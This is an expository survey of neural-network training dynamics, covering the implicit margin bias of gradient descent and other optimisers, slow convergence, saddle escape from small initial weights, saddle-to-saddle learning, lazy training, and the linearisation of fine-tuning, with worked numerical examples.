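Bias terms and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, break the scaling rule. In 2022, the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* described the implicit bias of gradient descent in such non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends most of the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, whose departure from the scaling rule grows more slowly than the leading term as the weights grow.

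An example is the two-weight network with a skip connection added around its first layer. For input 1, the hidden value is 1 + a and the output is b(1 + a) = ab + b. The term b breaks the scaling rule, but it grows only in proportion to the length of the weight vector, while ab grows like the length squared. Cai and colleagues keep only the leading part, here ab, and call it the homogenisation of the network. Under the exponential loss, the flow conserves (1 + a)² − b², so the weights again approach the direction a = b, which maximises the margin of ab.

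The general theorem requires a lower starting loss than the homogeneous one, because the network must separate the data by more than the error from ignoring the smaller terms. In the example, the output must exceed the length of the weights, whereas a homogeneous network needs only a positive output. Once this condition holds, a modified margin increases and the direction of the weights converges. If the gradients are also continuous and nearly homogeneous, the limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for the homogenisation. The first two conclusions cover ReLU networks with biases and residual networks without batch normalisation. The theorem excludes normalisation layers and softmax attention, so it does not apply to standard transformers.

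In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) analyse networks that can include normalisation layers. They allow different groups of weights to scale at different rates, and find that gradient flow then favours solutions that minimise the norm of only some weights. In simple examples, this makes the classifier less robust to changes in its inputs.

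The margin also depends on the training algorithm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies two optimisers common in language-model training. Adam, without the small constant that normally stabilises its division, reaches KKT points of a margin problem that measures the weights by their largest absolute value. For a linear classifier with one example, (1, 2) with label +1, gradient flow converges to the direction (1, 2), while this version of Adam converges to (1, 1). For Muon, the margin problem measures each weight matrix by its largest singular value. These results assume that the weights converge in direction, that the limiting direction has a positive margin, and that the learning rate decays fast enough. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule.

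*The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (2025) shows that, for noisy steps on networks with kinks, the limit directions of the weights satisfy a stationarity condition for the margin. This condition implies the KKT conditions if the margin stays away from zero, but the analysis cannot always guarantee that it does.

### How long the limit takes

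In the two-weight network, b/a is close to 1 only when the output ab is much larger than the conserved difference a² − b². The table shows how far the ratio has moved at two values of the loss.

| Start (a, b) | b/a at loss 10⁻⁶ | b/a at loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| (20, 0) | 0.03 | 0.46 |

From (2, 0), the loss reaches 10⁻⁶ after about 39,000 units of time. From (20, 0), the ratio at that loss still mostly reflects the start. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) finds the same dependence on the start in diagonal linear networks, in which each hidden unit passes on a single input. In such a network with D layers and starting weights of size α, the influence of the start fades only when the loss falls to about e^(−cα^D) for some constant c. Some of the limiting behaviour appears only at losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

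A third layer can make the wait much longer. Vardi and colleagues consider a diagonal linear network whose output on the input (1, 1) is u₁³ + u₂³ when all three layers have the same weights (u₁, u₂). If u₁ = u₂ at the start, they stay equal, and the limit is a KKT direction that does not locally maximise the margin. A small initial difference changes the limit, because 1/u₂ − 1/u₁ is conserved while both weights grow. From (1, 0.99), u₂ converges to 99 while u₁ goes to infinity, so the direction converges to the first axis, which does maximise the margin. But at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the ratio u₂/u₁ is still 0.95, and it falls to ½ only at a loss of about 10^(−474,000), so any practical run would stop near the equal-weight direction.

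Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove a lower limit on the waiting time for a nonlinear network. Two ReLU units with biases compute

max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0),

and the training inputs are −1 and 1 with labels −1 and +1. The best boundary is x = 0, which is as far as possible from both. Gradient descent converges to it, but the distance to it shrinks only like 1/log t for almost every start from which the network already classifies both points correctly.

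Once each unit is active on only one of the two inputs, the boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows like log t. With w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.3 and zero biases, the numerator tends to 1.25. The boundary starts at the ideal point, but training first pushes it away. After 10⁶ units of time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size), it is about 0.08 from the ideal point, and after 10¹² it is still about 0.04 away.

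Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 random starts, of which 2,368 reached a small loss. In about a tenth of these, the numerator ended at 1 or more. The boundary would then come within 0.01 of the ideal point only once the denominator reached about 100, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

The guaranteed rates are even weaker for deep networks. Cai and colleagues bound the relative gap between their modified margin and the normalised margin by a multiple of (log t)^(−1/M), where M is the order of near-homogeneity. A residual network with 50 layers has M = 50, so log t must grow by a factor of 2⁵⁰ to halve this bound. The true gap may shrink faster than the bound does.

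Lyu and Li measured the margin of a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With a fixed learning rate, the normalised margin grew by only about 0.00018 over 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin grew by about 0.0012 over the same number of epochs. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent.

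## What does linearisation show when training starts from small weights?

Local analysis can also describe the start of training, when the weights are far from any minimum. Suppose each hidden unit outputs zero when its weights are zero, as tanh and ReLU units without bias terms do. Zero weights are then an equilibrium of any network with two or more layers, and for most data this equilibrium is a saddle. Small random weights start close to the saddle, and the loss hardly changes until they escape. The escape time depends mainly on how many layers start small.

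### Two layers

Consider a network with output Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢᵀx), where σ is smooth, σ(0) = 0 and the slope of σ at zero is 1, as for tanh. While the weights are small, the output is close to Σᵢ aᵢwᵢᵀx and tiny compared with the targets. With the square loss averaged over the examples, the linearised flow is

daᵢ/dt = gᵀwᵢ, dwᵢ/dt = aᵢg,

where g is the average of yₙxₙ. Let Γ be the length of g. For each unit, the sum of aᵢ and the component of wᵢ along g grows like e^(Γt), and their difference shrinks like e^(−Γt). The part of wᵢ perpendicular to g does not move. Weights of initial size ε therefore take a time of about log(1/ε)/Γ to reach size 1. For Γ = 1 and ε = 0.01 this is 4.6, in line with the logistic solution for the two-weight network.

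The linearised flow stays accurate for most of the plateau. When both weights of the two-weight network with target 1 have reached 0.1, the output is 0.01, so the true growth rate is 1% below the linearised one. Replacing tanh(0.1) by 0.1 adds an error of 0.3%. The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply to the saddle at zero weights if the network has d > 1 inputs, because each unit then contributes d − 1 neutral directions. Estimating the escape time does not require the theorem, only a bound on the terms that linearisation drops.

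By the end of the plateau, every unit's incoming weights point in the direction of g or the opposite direction, so the network first learns a nearly linear function of the form c·gᵀx. With several outputs, g becomes a matrix with singular values s₁ > s₂ > …, and the weights grow fastest along the patterns that belong to s₁. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, prove for the linearised system that when these components reach size 1, the rest are of order ε^(1−s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.03 if the singular values are 4 and 1, and about 0.63 if they are 4 and 3.6. In the second case, the patterns separate clearly only if ε is far smaller.

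If g is zero, as it is when the target is |x| and the inputs are symmetric about zero, the Hessian at the origin is also zero. Linearisation then predicts that the weights do not move, even in a two-layer network.

### Three or more layers

Take a linear network with three layers of one weight each, input 1 and target 1. The output is abc and the loss is (abc − 1)²/2. Near the origin, the leading non-constant term of the loss is −abc, which is cubic, so the Hessian is zero and the linearised weights never move. If all three weights start at the same value u, they stay equal and obey

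du/dt = u²(1 − u³).

While u is small, this is close to du/dt = u², whose solution is u(t) = 1/(1/u(0) − t). Starting from u(0) = 0.01, the output reaches half the target at t ≈ 99. Making the starting weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by 900 time units, compared with 2.3 for two layers. With L ≥ 3 equal layers starting at ε, the plateau lasts about ε^(−(L−2))/(L − 2), which is 5,000 for four layers starting at 0.01.

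This slowness comes from starting near the origin. The same network has other equilibria, such as (0, 0, 1), where the Hessian has eigenvalues −1, 1 and 0. The point (0, 1, 1) is not an equilibrium, because the gradient there is nonzero. The table shows how long the output takes to reach half the target when some weights start at ε and the others at 1.

| Weights that start at ε | Nearest point with those weights at zero | Time for ε = 0.01 | Time for ε = 0.001 |
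|---|---|---|---|
| a | Not an equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a, b | Saddle with a negative eigenvalue | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| a, b, c | Saddle with zero Hessian | 99 | 999 |

Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the same pattern holds for fully connected networks with smooth activations. If the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at scale 1, the escape time is of order 1/Γ for r = 1, log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2 and ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for r ≥ 3. The total depth affects only the constant factor. Γ is again the length of the average of yₙxₙ, so one can compute it from the training set before training.

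Their proof linearises the activations but not the training dynamics. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost z, so the network behaves like a deep linear network, whose flow is still nonlinear in the weights. A linear network conserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers. With tanh, this difference changes slowly, and Rawal and DeWeese derive the exact rate for any smooth activation. The rate depends on zσ'(z) − σ(z), which for tanh is about −2z³/3, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1. The small layers therefore stay nearly balanced and grow together until they escape. Over that time they move by at least their own initial size, so they cannot be treated as fixed.

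The theorem assumes gradient flow on the square loss, one output, a nonzero Γ, and an activation with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero, such as tanh, GELU or SiLU. Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After they fitted its constant factor at a single starting scale on MNIST, it closely predicted the escape times at the other scales and on CIFAR-10. In a separate test with targets made of several nonlinear features, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average. Formulas that ignored the angles between the features were off by 38% to 49%, because features can partly cancel in the average of yₙxₙ.

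This cancellation matters because all the features leave the saddle together. With one output, the network's linear part grows along one direction, however many features the target has. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, moving along this direction can lower the loss by at most the share that the best linear fit explains. The theorem covers training only until the small layers reach a fixed small threshold, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open how the network learns the nonlinear remainder.

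### ReLU units align before they grow

A ReLU has no slope at zero, so the leading dynamics near the origin are not linear, even in a two-layer network. The calculation still starts in the same way. While the output is tiny, the error on each example is almost equal to the target with the sign reversed, so the units do not influence one another. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, describes this decoupling as the key idea of the analysis. Each unit follows

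daᵢ/dt = D(wᵢ)ᵀwᵢ, dwᵢ/dt = aᵢD(wᵢ),

where D(w) is the sum of yₙxₙ over the examples with wᵀxₙ > 0, divided by the total number of examples. It takes the place of g, and it changes whenever the unit switches on or off for an example. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies their velocities by c, so the system is homogeneous, but solutions do not add up as they would in a linear system.

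Suppose there are two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and targets 2 and 4. D is (1, 2) for a unit active on both examples, and (1, 0) or (0, 2) for a unit active on only one. Units with positive output weights therefore turn towards one of these three directions, depending on where they start. A unit whose output weight is negative and as large in magnitude as its incoming weights shrinks towards zero or switches off for both examples.

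Suppose a unit is active on both examples, a starts equal to the length of w, and w starts at 60 degrees to (1, 2). The part of w perpendicular to (1, 2) does not change, so w comes within 5 degrees of (1, 2) after growing tenfold, which takes about 1.2 units of time. If w started with length 0.0001, its length is now 0.001 and the unit's output is still negligible. Reaching length 1 takes another 3.1 units of time. Starting with smaller weights lengthens the growth time but not the turning time. This is why the units seem to turn first and grow later, although they do both from the start. If the output weights are fixed at size 1, w turns much faster because its turning speed is then inversely proportional to its length.

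Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, studied this early alignment in networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent. Later work proved versions of it under various assumptions about the data. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) illustrates one such theorem with a network of 50 hidden units and two-dimensional inputs. Some units switched off permanently, and each of the others aligned with one of two directions set by the data. The units grew only after this alignment, and the loss fell in two sharp drops.

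*Compressive Sensing* describes the extension of these findings beyond two layers as widely open. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) review a more general result for homogeneous networks from their earlier papers. If the weights of a network of order L start at size δ, they stay of order δ for a time T/δ^(L−2), where T does not depend on δ. In the network abc with equal weights, for example, the weights have only doubled from 0.01 to 0.02 by t = 50. Meanwhile, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the KKT conditions for maximising the correlation between the outputs and the targets at fixed weight length, although from some starting directions they shrink instead. Unlike the two-layer results, the theorem does not give the number of distinct directions the hidden units end up with.

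For networks with ReLU units, the KKT conditions also imply that each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have the same length if the correlation is positive. If a unit's incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights are therefore zero too. In experiments, many units reach this state early in training, so only a few are in use when the network's weights leave the origin.

### From one saddle to the next

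The network learns in stages in the two-example problem if the targets are 2 and −4. Units with positive output weights turn towards (1, 0) and grow like e^t, while those with negative output weights turn towards (0, 1) and grow like e^(2t). If one aligned unit of size 0.0001 serves each example, the network reaches half of the second target at t ≈ 5 and half of the first at t ≈ 9.6. The loss falls from 5 to 1, plateaus, and then falls to 0. During the plateau, the weights are close to a second saddle, where one unit fits its example and the other is still almost zero.

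Near this saddle, the escape calculation is the same as at the origin, but with the remaining errors in place of the targets. Each plateau can therefore be analysed by linearising around its own saddle, but the drop between two plateaus cannot, because the weights move a distance of order 1. Predicting where they go next requires following the nonlinear flow.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this into an algorithm for two-layer networks. It treats each unit as either dormant, with weights near zero, or active. While the active units sit at a minimum of their own loss, each dormant unit turns to increase its utility U, the correlation between its output and the remaining errors. If κ is the order of the leading term of U in the unit's weights, a unit with weights of length ρ grows at the rate

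dρ/dt = κUρ^(κ−1).

The time a dormant unit takes to reach length 1 grows with log(1/ρ) for κ = 2 and with ρ^(−(κ−2)) for κ > 2. A two-layer network with quadratic activations has κ = 3, so this time grows with 1/ρ, as it does in a three-layer linear network. When the first dormant unit reaches length 1, the algorithm makes it active, minimises the loss over all the active units together, and starts again with the new errors. Active units can become dormant again.

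The sequence of predicted drops matched experiments on several architectures. Kunin and colleagues also applied the algorithm to networks with quadratic activations that learn modular addition, and it predicts that these networks learn the target's Fourier components one at a time, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. They prove that the algorithm agrees with gradient flow in the limit of vanishing starting weights, but their proof covers only diagonal linear networks, and the general case remains open.

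Some facts about the route between saddles are exact. Zhang and colleagues show that any equilibrium of a narrow network gives equilibria of a wider one, either by adding a unit with zero weights or by duplicating a unit and dividing its output weight between the copies. They also show that two hidden units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal, and that a unit with zero weights stays at zero if its output is zero there. The weight settings with equal or zero units form invariant manifolds, surfaces that gradient flow never leaves. On these surfaces, the wide network computes the same function as a narrower one. These results hold for any loss that is twice differentiable in the output, and they cover fully connected layers, convolutional networks and self-attention, the operation at the core of transformers.

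If training stays near these surfaces, the network moves from one saddle to the next by using one or a few more units each time, and the function it computes becomes more complex at each step. A ReLU network gains kinks, a linear network gains rank, and an attention layer gains heads. The theorems prove only that such paths exist. Zhang and colleagues describe their arguments for why training follows these paths as heuristic, and base them on local analysis of two special cases.

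In two-layer linear networks, all units grow at the same rate and turn towards the same pattern, which is determined by the data. If each unit's output is quadratic in its incoming weights, units grow at different rates. The simplest model is dv/dt = v², where v is a unit's weight. If two units start at 0.01 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second is only at 0.083. Under dv/dt = v, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1. So in the quadratic case, the unit with the largest starting weight grows first.

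Simulations confirmed predictions that follow from this difference. Making a linear network wider hardly changes its plateaus, but adding heads to a linear self-attention layer, which falls under the quadratic case, shortens them. Giving all the patterns in the data the same strength removes the intermediate plateaus in the linear network but only shortens them in the attention layer. Zhang and colleagues also found plateaus after starting a linear network from large weights of low rank, far from any saddle. Staged learning depends on whether training starts near an invariant manifold.

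Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Their early training dynamics are nearly linear, so their incoming weights become almost parallel. ReLU or linear units with proportional weights keep the same proportion and act as one unit. Tanh units do not, because tanh is not homogeneous, so nothing holds the network near a function that one unit can represent. The linearisation at the origin is as accurate for a tanh network as for a linear one, but it cannot show which of the two will reach another saddle.

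For deep networks, the proofs cover less of training. Kumar and Haupt study homogeneous networks near a saddle where some hidden units have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that a trajectory starting close enough to the saddle stays nearby for a long time, while those units' weights remain small and converge in direction. The output is not homogeneous in these small weights alone, but near the saddle it splits into a part that does not depend on them and a part that is homogeneous in them, so much of the earlier argument for the origin still applies.

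Kumar and Haupt have only experimental evidence for what happens after the escape. In their experiments, gradient descent approached another saddle of the same kind, and the units that were off stayed off until it reached that saddle. They used this observation to design a training method called Neuron Pursuit, which starts with one hidden unit per layer, minimises the loss, adds a unit with chosen weights, and repeats. They say that proving saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

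### Networks whose whole path has been analysed

Martin and colleagues worked out when each singular value emerges in two-layer linear networks. They also prove that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at each intermediate point that training approaches. Comparable results exist for a few small problems in nonlinear networks.

In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study one of the smallest networks in which units first behave alike and then separate. The target is the sum of two ReLU units whose weight vectors v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. The network has the same form, with trainable vectors w₁ and w₂ and output weights fixed at 1, and the inputs are Gaussian. Averaging over all inputs smooths out the kinks from the ReLUs, so the loss has a Hessian wherever w₁ and w₂ are both nonzero.

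From small weights, w₁ and w₂ quickly turn towards the bisector of v₁ and v₂. The output weights are not small, so there is no initial plateau, as in the first row of the table. Within a fixed time, w₁ and w₂ grow to nearly the same length r (about 0.76 at 90 degrees), which brings them close to a saddle where w₁ = w₂ and the two units act as a single unit.

Linearising at this saddle shows how the symmetry breaks. The most unstable direction moves the vectors apart within the plane of v₁ and v₂, and its eigenvalue is about −0.60 when v₁ and v₂ are 90 degrees apart. Moving the vectors apart in any direction outside the plane has an eigenvalue half as large. One eigenvalue is zero, because lengthening one vector along the bisector and shortening the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

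The eigenvalue alone does not determine the escape time, which also depends on how far apart the vectors are when they reach the saddle. Li and colleagues therefore follow the separation from the start. For d inputs and Gaussian starting weights with standard deviation σ, the time until the vectors visibly separate is

(1/μ − 1) log(1/σ) + ½ log d,

up to a bounded error, where −μ is the most negative eigenvalue. At 90 degrees, the coefficient of log(1/σ) is about 0.68. A hundred times more inputs add about 2.3 units of time. In simulations with σ = 10⁻⁴, the fitted coefficients of log d were 0.48 and 0.55, and the time from separation to convergence hardly depended on d. The formula requires σd to be small, with logarithmic corrections, and some sign conditions on the starting weights, which hold with a probability that does not shrink as d grows. An analysis that covers random starts with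 high probability is still missing.

Li and colleagues prove a stronger result, though it gives no training times. Every equilibrium with both vectors nonzero is either a perfect fit or a saddle with a negative eigenvalue, and gradient flow converges to a perfect fit from almost all initial weights, large or small. The convergence result combines the local analysis of the saddles with a proof that the trajectory converges and avoids zero weights.

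With an exponential loss, training can escape the origin and then stall without approaching another saddle. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (Wang and Ma, 2023) follows the training of a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights from random initial weights to its limit. In the training data, all the positive examples share one input and all the negative examples share another, at a small angle Δ to the first. There are p times as many positive examples as negative ones.

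The surviving units with positive output weights first turn towards the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. This direction activates them on both inputs, so the network classifies every example as positive. In the main example, where p is 4 and Δ is 12 degrees, accuracy stays at 80% for a time proportional to p/Δ². When this plateau ends, the network classifies every example correctly. The positive units then switch off on the negative input, and later the surviving negative units switch on again for the positive input. The weights finally converge to a direction that depends on the initial weights and does not even locally maximise the margin.

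The proof is local only in its first phase, while the weights are small. After that, it tracks which units are active on which input, which is feasible because there are only two distinct inputs. The theorem also requires the ratio of first-layer to second-layer starting weights to be at most of order Δ⁸, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ when the angle Δ is 12 degrees. Wang and Ma saw similar phases in simulations with noise added to the inputs.

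## When does a nonlinear network train like a linear model throughout?

Linearising at a saddle or a minimum describes training only near that point, but some nonlinear networks follow a simpler model throughout training. Very wide networks, and networks whose outputs have a large scale, stay close to their first-order expansion at the starting weights, so they train like a model that is linear in its weights. Some ReLU networks instead follow the training path of a linear network, because symmetry in the data cancels the effect of the ReLU's kink.

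### The tangent kernel

Let K be the tangent kernel of the training examples, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of their outputs. Under gradient flow on the square loss, the vector f of outputs obeys

df/dt = −K(f − y),

where y holds the targets. This equation is exact for any smooth network, and the training dynamics are nonlinear only because K changes with the weights. If K stays constant, the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k shrinks like e^(−kt), however far the weights move.

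Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler found in 2018 that the kernel K stays constant in certain networks as their width goes to infinity. K stays nearly constant if the output curves little along the training path.

To see how little is enough, take one example whose output has an error e. Let G be the length of the output's gradient, and let C be the output's largest curvature, the largest absolute eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. This matrix belongs to the output, while the Hessian in earlier sections belongs to the loss. To remove the error, the weights must travel a distance of about e/G. Over that distance the gradient can change by about Ce/G, which is a fraction

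κ = eC/G²

of its own length. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use this number as their criterion. If κ is much smaller than 1, the network stays close to its linearisation until the error is gone, which they call lazy training. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In the two-weight network with output ab and target 1, C is 1 and G² is a² + b². At the starting point (10, 0), κ is 0.01, and the product ab rose exponentially without a plateau. At (0.01, 0.01), κ is about 5,000, and the product stayed on a long plateau before rising suddenly.

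### A large output scale

Multiplying the output by a large number α makes κ small, provided the output starts at zero. For example, if the output is α(ab − 1), the starting weights are a = b = 1 and the target is 1, then the initial gradient is α(1, 1). So G² = 2α², C = α and e = 1, which gives κ = 1/(2α).

The linearised output is α((a − 1) + (b − 1)), and it reaches the target when each weight has moved by 1/(2α). At that point the true output is

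α((1 + 1/(2α))² − 1) = 1 + 1/(4α),

so the neglected term is 1/(4α) of the target. The true flow stops slightly earlier, where ab = 1 + 1/α.

| α | Move of each weight, linearised | Move of each weight, true | Neglected term | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0488 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.00499 | 0.25% | 1% |

This works because the solution satisfies ab = 1 + 1/α. A large α puts the solution close to the starting point, so the weights never move far enough for the output to curve noticeably. Without the −1, the output would start at α, the product ab would have to fall from 1 to 1/α, and κ would approach ½ instead of 0. In larger networks, Chizat and colleagues obtain a zero initial output by subtracting the network's output at initialisation, or by starting with pairs of hidden units with equal incoming weights and opposite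 outgoing weights.

They prove that, over any fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order 1/α and the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by order 1/α. The bounds hold for unlimited time if the loss is also strongly convex in the outputs, as the square loss is, and the gradients of the training outputs are linearly independent at the start of training.

Under these conditions, Poggio and colleagues' comparison with linear regression on "virtual data" is accurate if the virtual inputs are taken to be the gradients at the start of training rather than its end. Training approaches the perfect fit nearest the starting weights. The argument uses no equilibrium or topological conjugacy, and its error bounds limit how far apart the two training paths can be.

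The exponential loss does not meet the condition on curvature, and training with it eventually takes any network with finite α out of the lazy regime. In the example, each weight must move by q/(2α) to reach an output q, and the term neglected by the linearisation is then a fraction q/(4α) of the output. For α = 100, this fraction reaches 10% at q = 40, where the loss e^(−q) is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The linearisation is therefore accurate for any practical run, but it does not determine the limiting direction of the weights.

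### Large width

In a wide network, the error at the start has an ordinary size and the curvature is small. Liu and colleagues work this out for a network with one input x, m hidden units and output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢσ(wᵢx),

where each vᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1 and the wᵢ start as standard Gaussian numbers. Each weight affects only its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries vᵢσ''(wᵢx)x²/√m. Its largest eigenvalue shrinks like 1/√m. The squared length of the gradient is the average of σ'(wᵢx)²x² over the units, which does not shrink. κ therefore falls like 1/√m.

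For σ = tanh, x = 1 and m = 10,000, C is at most 0.0077 and G² is about 0.46. Reducing an error of 1 to zero moves the weight vector by about 1.5, which changes the gradient by less than 2% of its length.

The linearisation becomes accurate as the network gets wider because the curvature shrinks. A common explanation of this regime is that the weights hardly move, but Liu and colleagues object that this depends on how one measures the movement. In the example, each weight moves by only about 0.015, but the whole vector moves by 1.5, and this distance does not shrink with width. A large output scale instead leaves the ratio C/G² of the original network unchanged and reduces the error relative to the scale of the output.

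Width alone does not guarantee that a network trains like a linear model throughout. If the network ends in a tanh, the kernel is multiplied by the tanh's squared slope. As the tanh's output grows from 0 to 0.8, its slope falls from 1 to 0.36, so the kernel falls to about 13% of its initial value, whatever the width. Networks trained with cross-entropy usually avoid this because the final nonlinearity is part of the loss, not the network.

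A narrow layer also keeps an otherwise wide network from becoming linear in its weights. Suppose a single weight b multiplies the output g of a wide network. The mixed second derivatives of bg with respect to b and the wide network's weights are the gradient of g, which stays the same size as the width grows. Liu and colleagues also construct wide networks that gradient descent trains to zero loss even though their kernel changes substantially.

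### Why the kink does not matter in a wide network

With ReLU units, the output of the network above is piecewise linear in the wᵢ. Its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so κ does not account for the kinks. The kernel changes only when a unit switches on or off, and convergence proofs can bound how often this happens. Chizat and colleagues, whose own theorems assume a smooth network, cite several such proofs from 2018 and 2019.

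Suppose there is a single example with input 1 and an error of 1, and m is again 10,000. The kernel is the fraction of units that are active, which is about ½. Inactive units do not move. Each active unit moves by about 2/√m = 0.02, and about 0.8% of all units start between 0 and 0.02. Half of these have a positive vᵢ and move away from the kink, so about 0.4% of all units can switch off. The kernel therefore falls from about 0.5 to no less than about 0.496, and this change shrinks like 1/√m.

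With many examples, the proof must also show that the weights stay near their starting values throughout training. Suppose all eigenvalues of K are positive at the start, as they typically are when no two inputs are parallel. If few units switch, the eigenvalues remain bounded away from zero, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality then limits how far the weights can move. If the network is wide enough for the number of examples, this distance is too short for many units to switch, so the eigenvalues stay bounded away from zero and the loss falls exponentially to zero. The proof does not require a Hessian at the kink.

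### Networks that leave the lazy regime

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of practical networks. In one experiment, they trained a network with 50 hidden units to match the outputs of a ReLU network with three hidden units, using 1,000 examples with 100 input entries each. The test loss increased with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. When the starting weights were small, the hidden units moved towards the directions used by the three-unit network. In the lazy regime, they stayed near their random starting directions and the network fitted the examples by small adjustments.

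The scale of the output, s(m), determines whether a two-layer network becomes lazy as its width m grows. If the units' outputs average to zero over the random initialisation, κ is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m·s(m)). With s = 1/√m this bound goes to zero, so the network becomes lazy. With s = 1/m the bound does not go to zero, because each unit contributes so little that, to fit the target, it has to move by an amount that does not shrink as m grows. In experiments, the test loss at large widths was high with s = 1/√m but stayed close to zero with s = 1/m.

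Chizat and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with α between 1 and 10⁷. Test accuracy dropped as α increased, then levelled off. They then made two standard networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, seven or eight times wider to give the linearised versions a better chance of performing well.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
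| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

After training with α = 10⁷, every ReLU was active on the same inputs as before training, so these networks were lazy. But they did not fit their training data, which an overparametrised linear model should be able to do. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to kernels with very unequal eigenvalues, which leave some errors almost unchanged for any practical training time. Part of the gap in test accuracy may therefore come from slow optimisation. Other methods that learn no features reached much higher test accuracies of 82.3% and 84.2%, and a linearised network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4%. All of these were still less accurate than the standard networks, so the experiment is good evidence that the standard networks gained from changing their features.

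### Fine-tuning large models

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on a new task. It is a more promising setting for linearisation because the pretrained features may already suit the task, so the weights may need to move less. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel stays stable in sufficiently wide networks that start from pretrained weights, including transformer decoders, the architecture of most language models. The proof does not establish whether real models are wide enough.

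*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning of the linearised model for several sizes of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Ordinary fine-tuning always gave the highest accuracy, but its advantage shrank as the models grew. The thesis attributes this to larger models having more spare weights, which keeps them closer to the tangent kernel.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) directly measured the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linearisation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. To keep training close to linear, they added a penalty of strength λ on the distance from the starting weights. The table shows their results for SST-2,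 a task of classifying text as positive or negative.

| λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between the outputs of the two models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The strongest penalties brought the two models modestly closer, which partly supports the conclusion of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues that a stronger penalty brings them together. Raising λ from 0 to 50 cut the distance the weights moved by almost 90%, but it cut the gap between the outputs by only about 40%. A weak penalty widened the gap. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the gap fell only from 1.47 to 1.06, and the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

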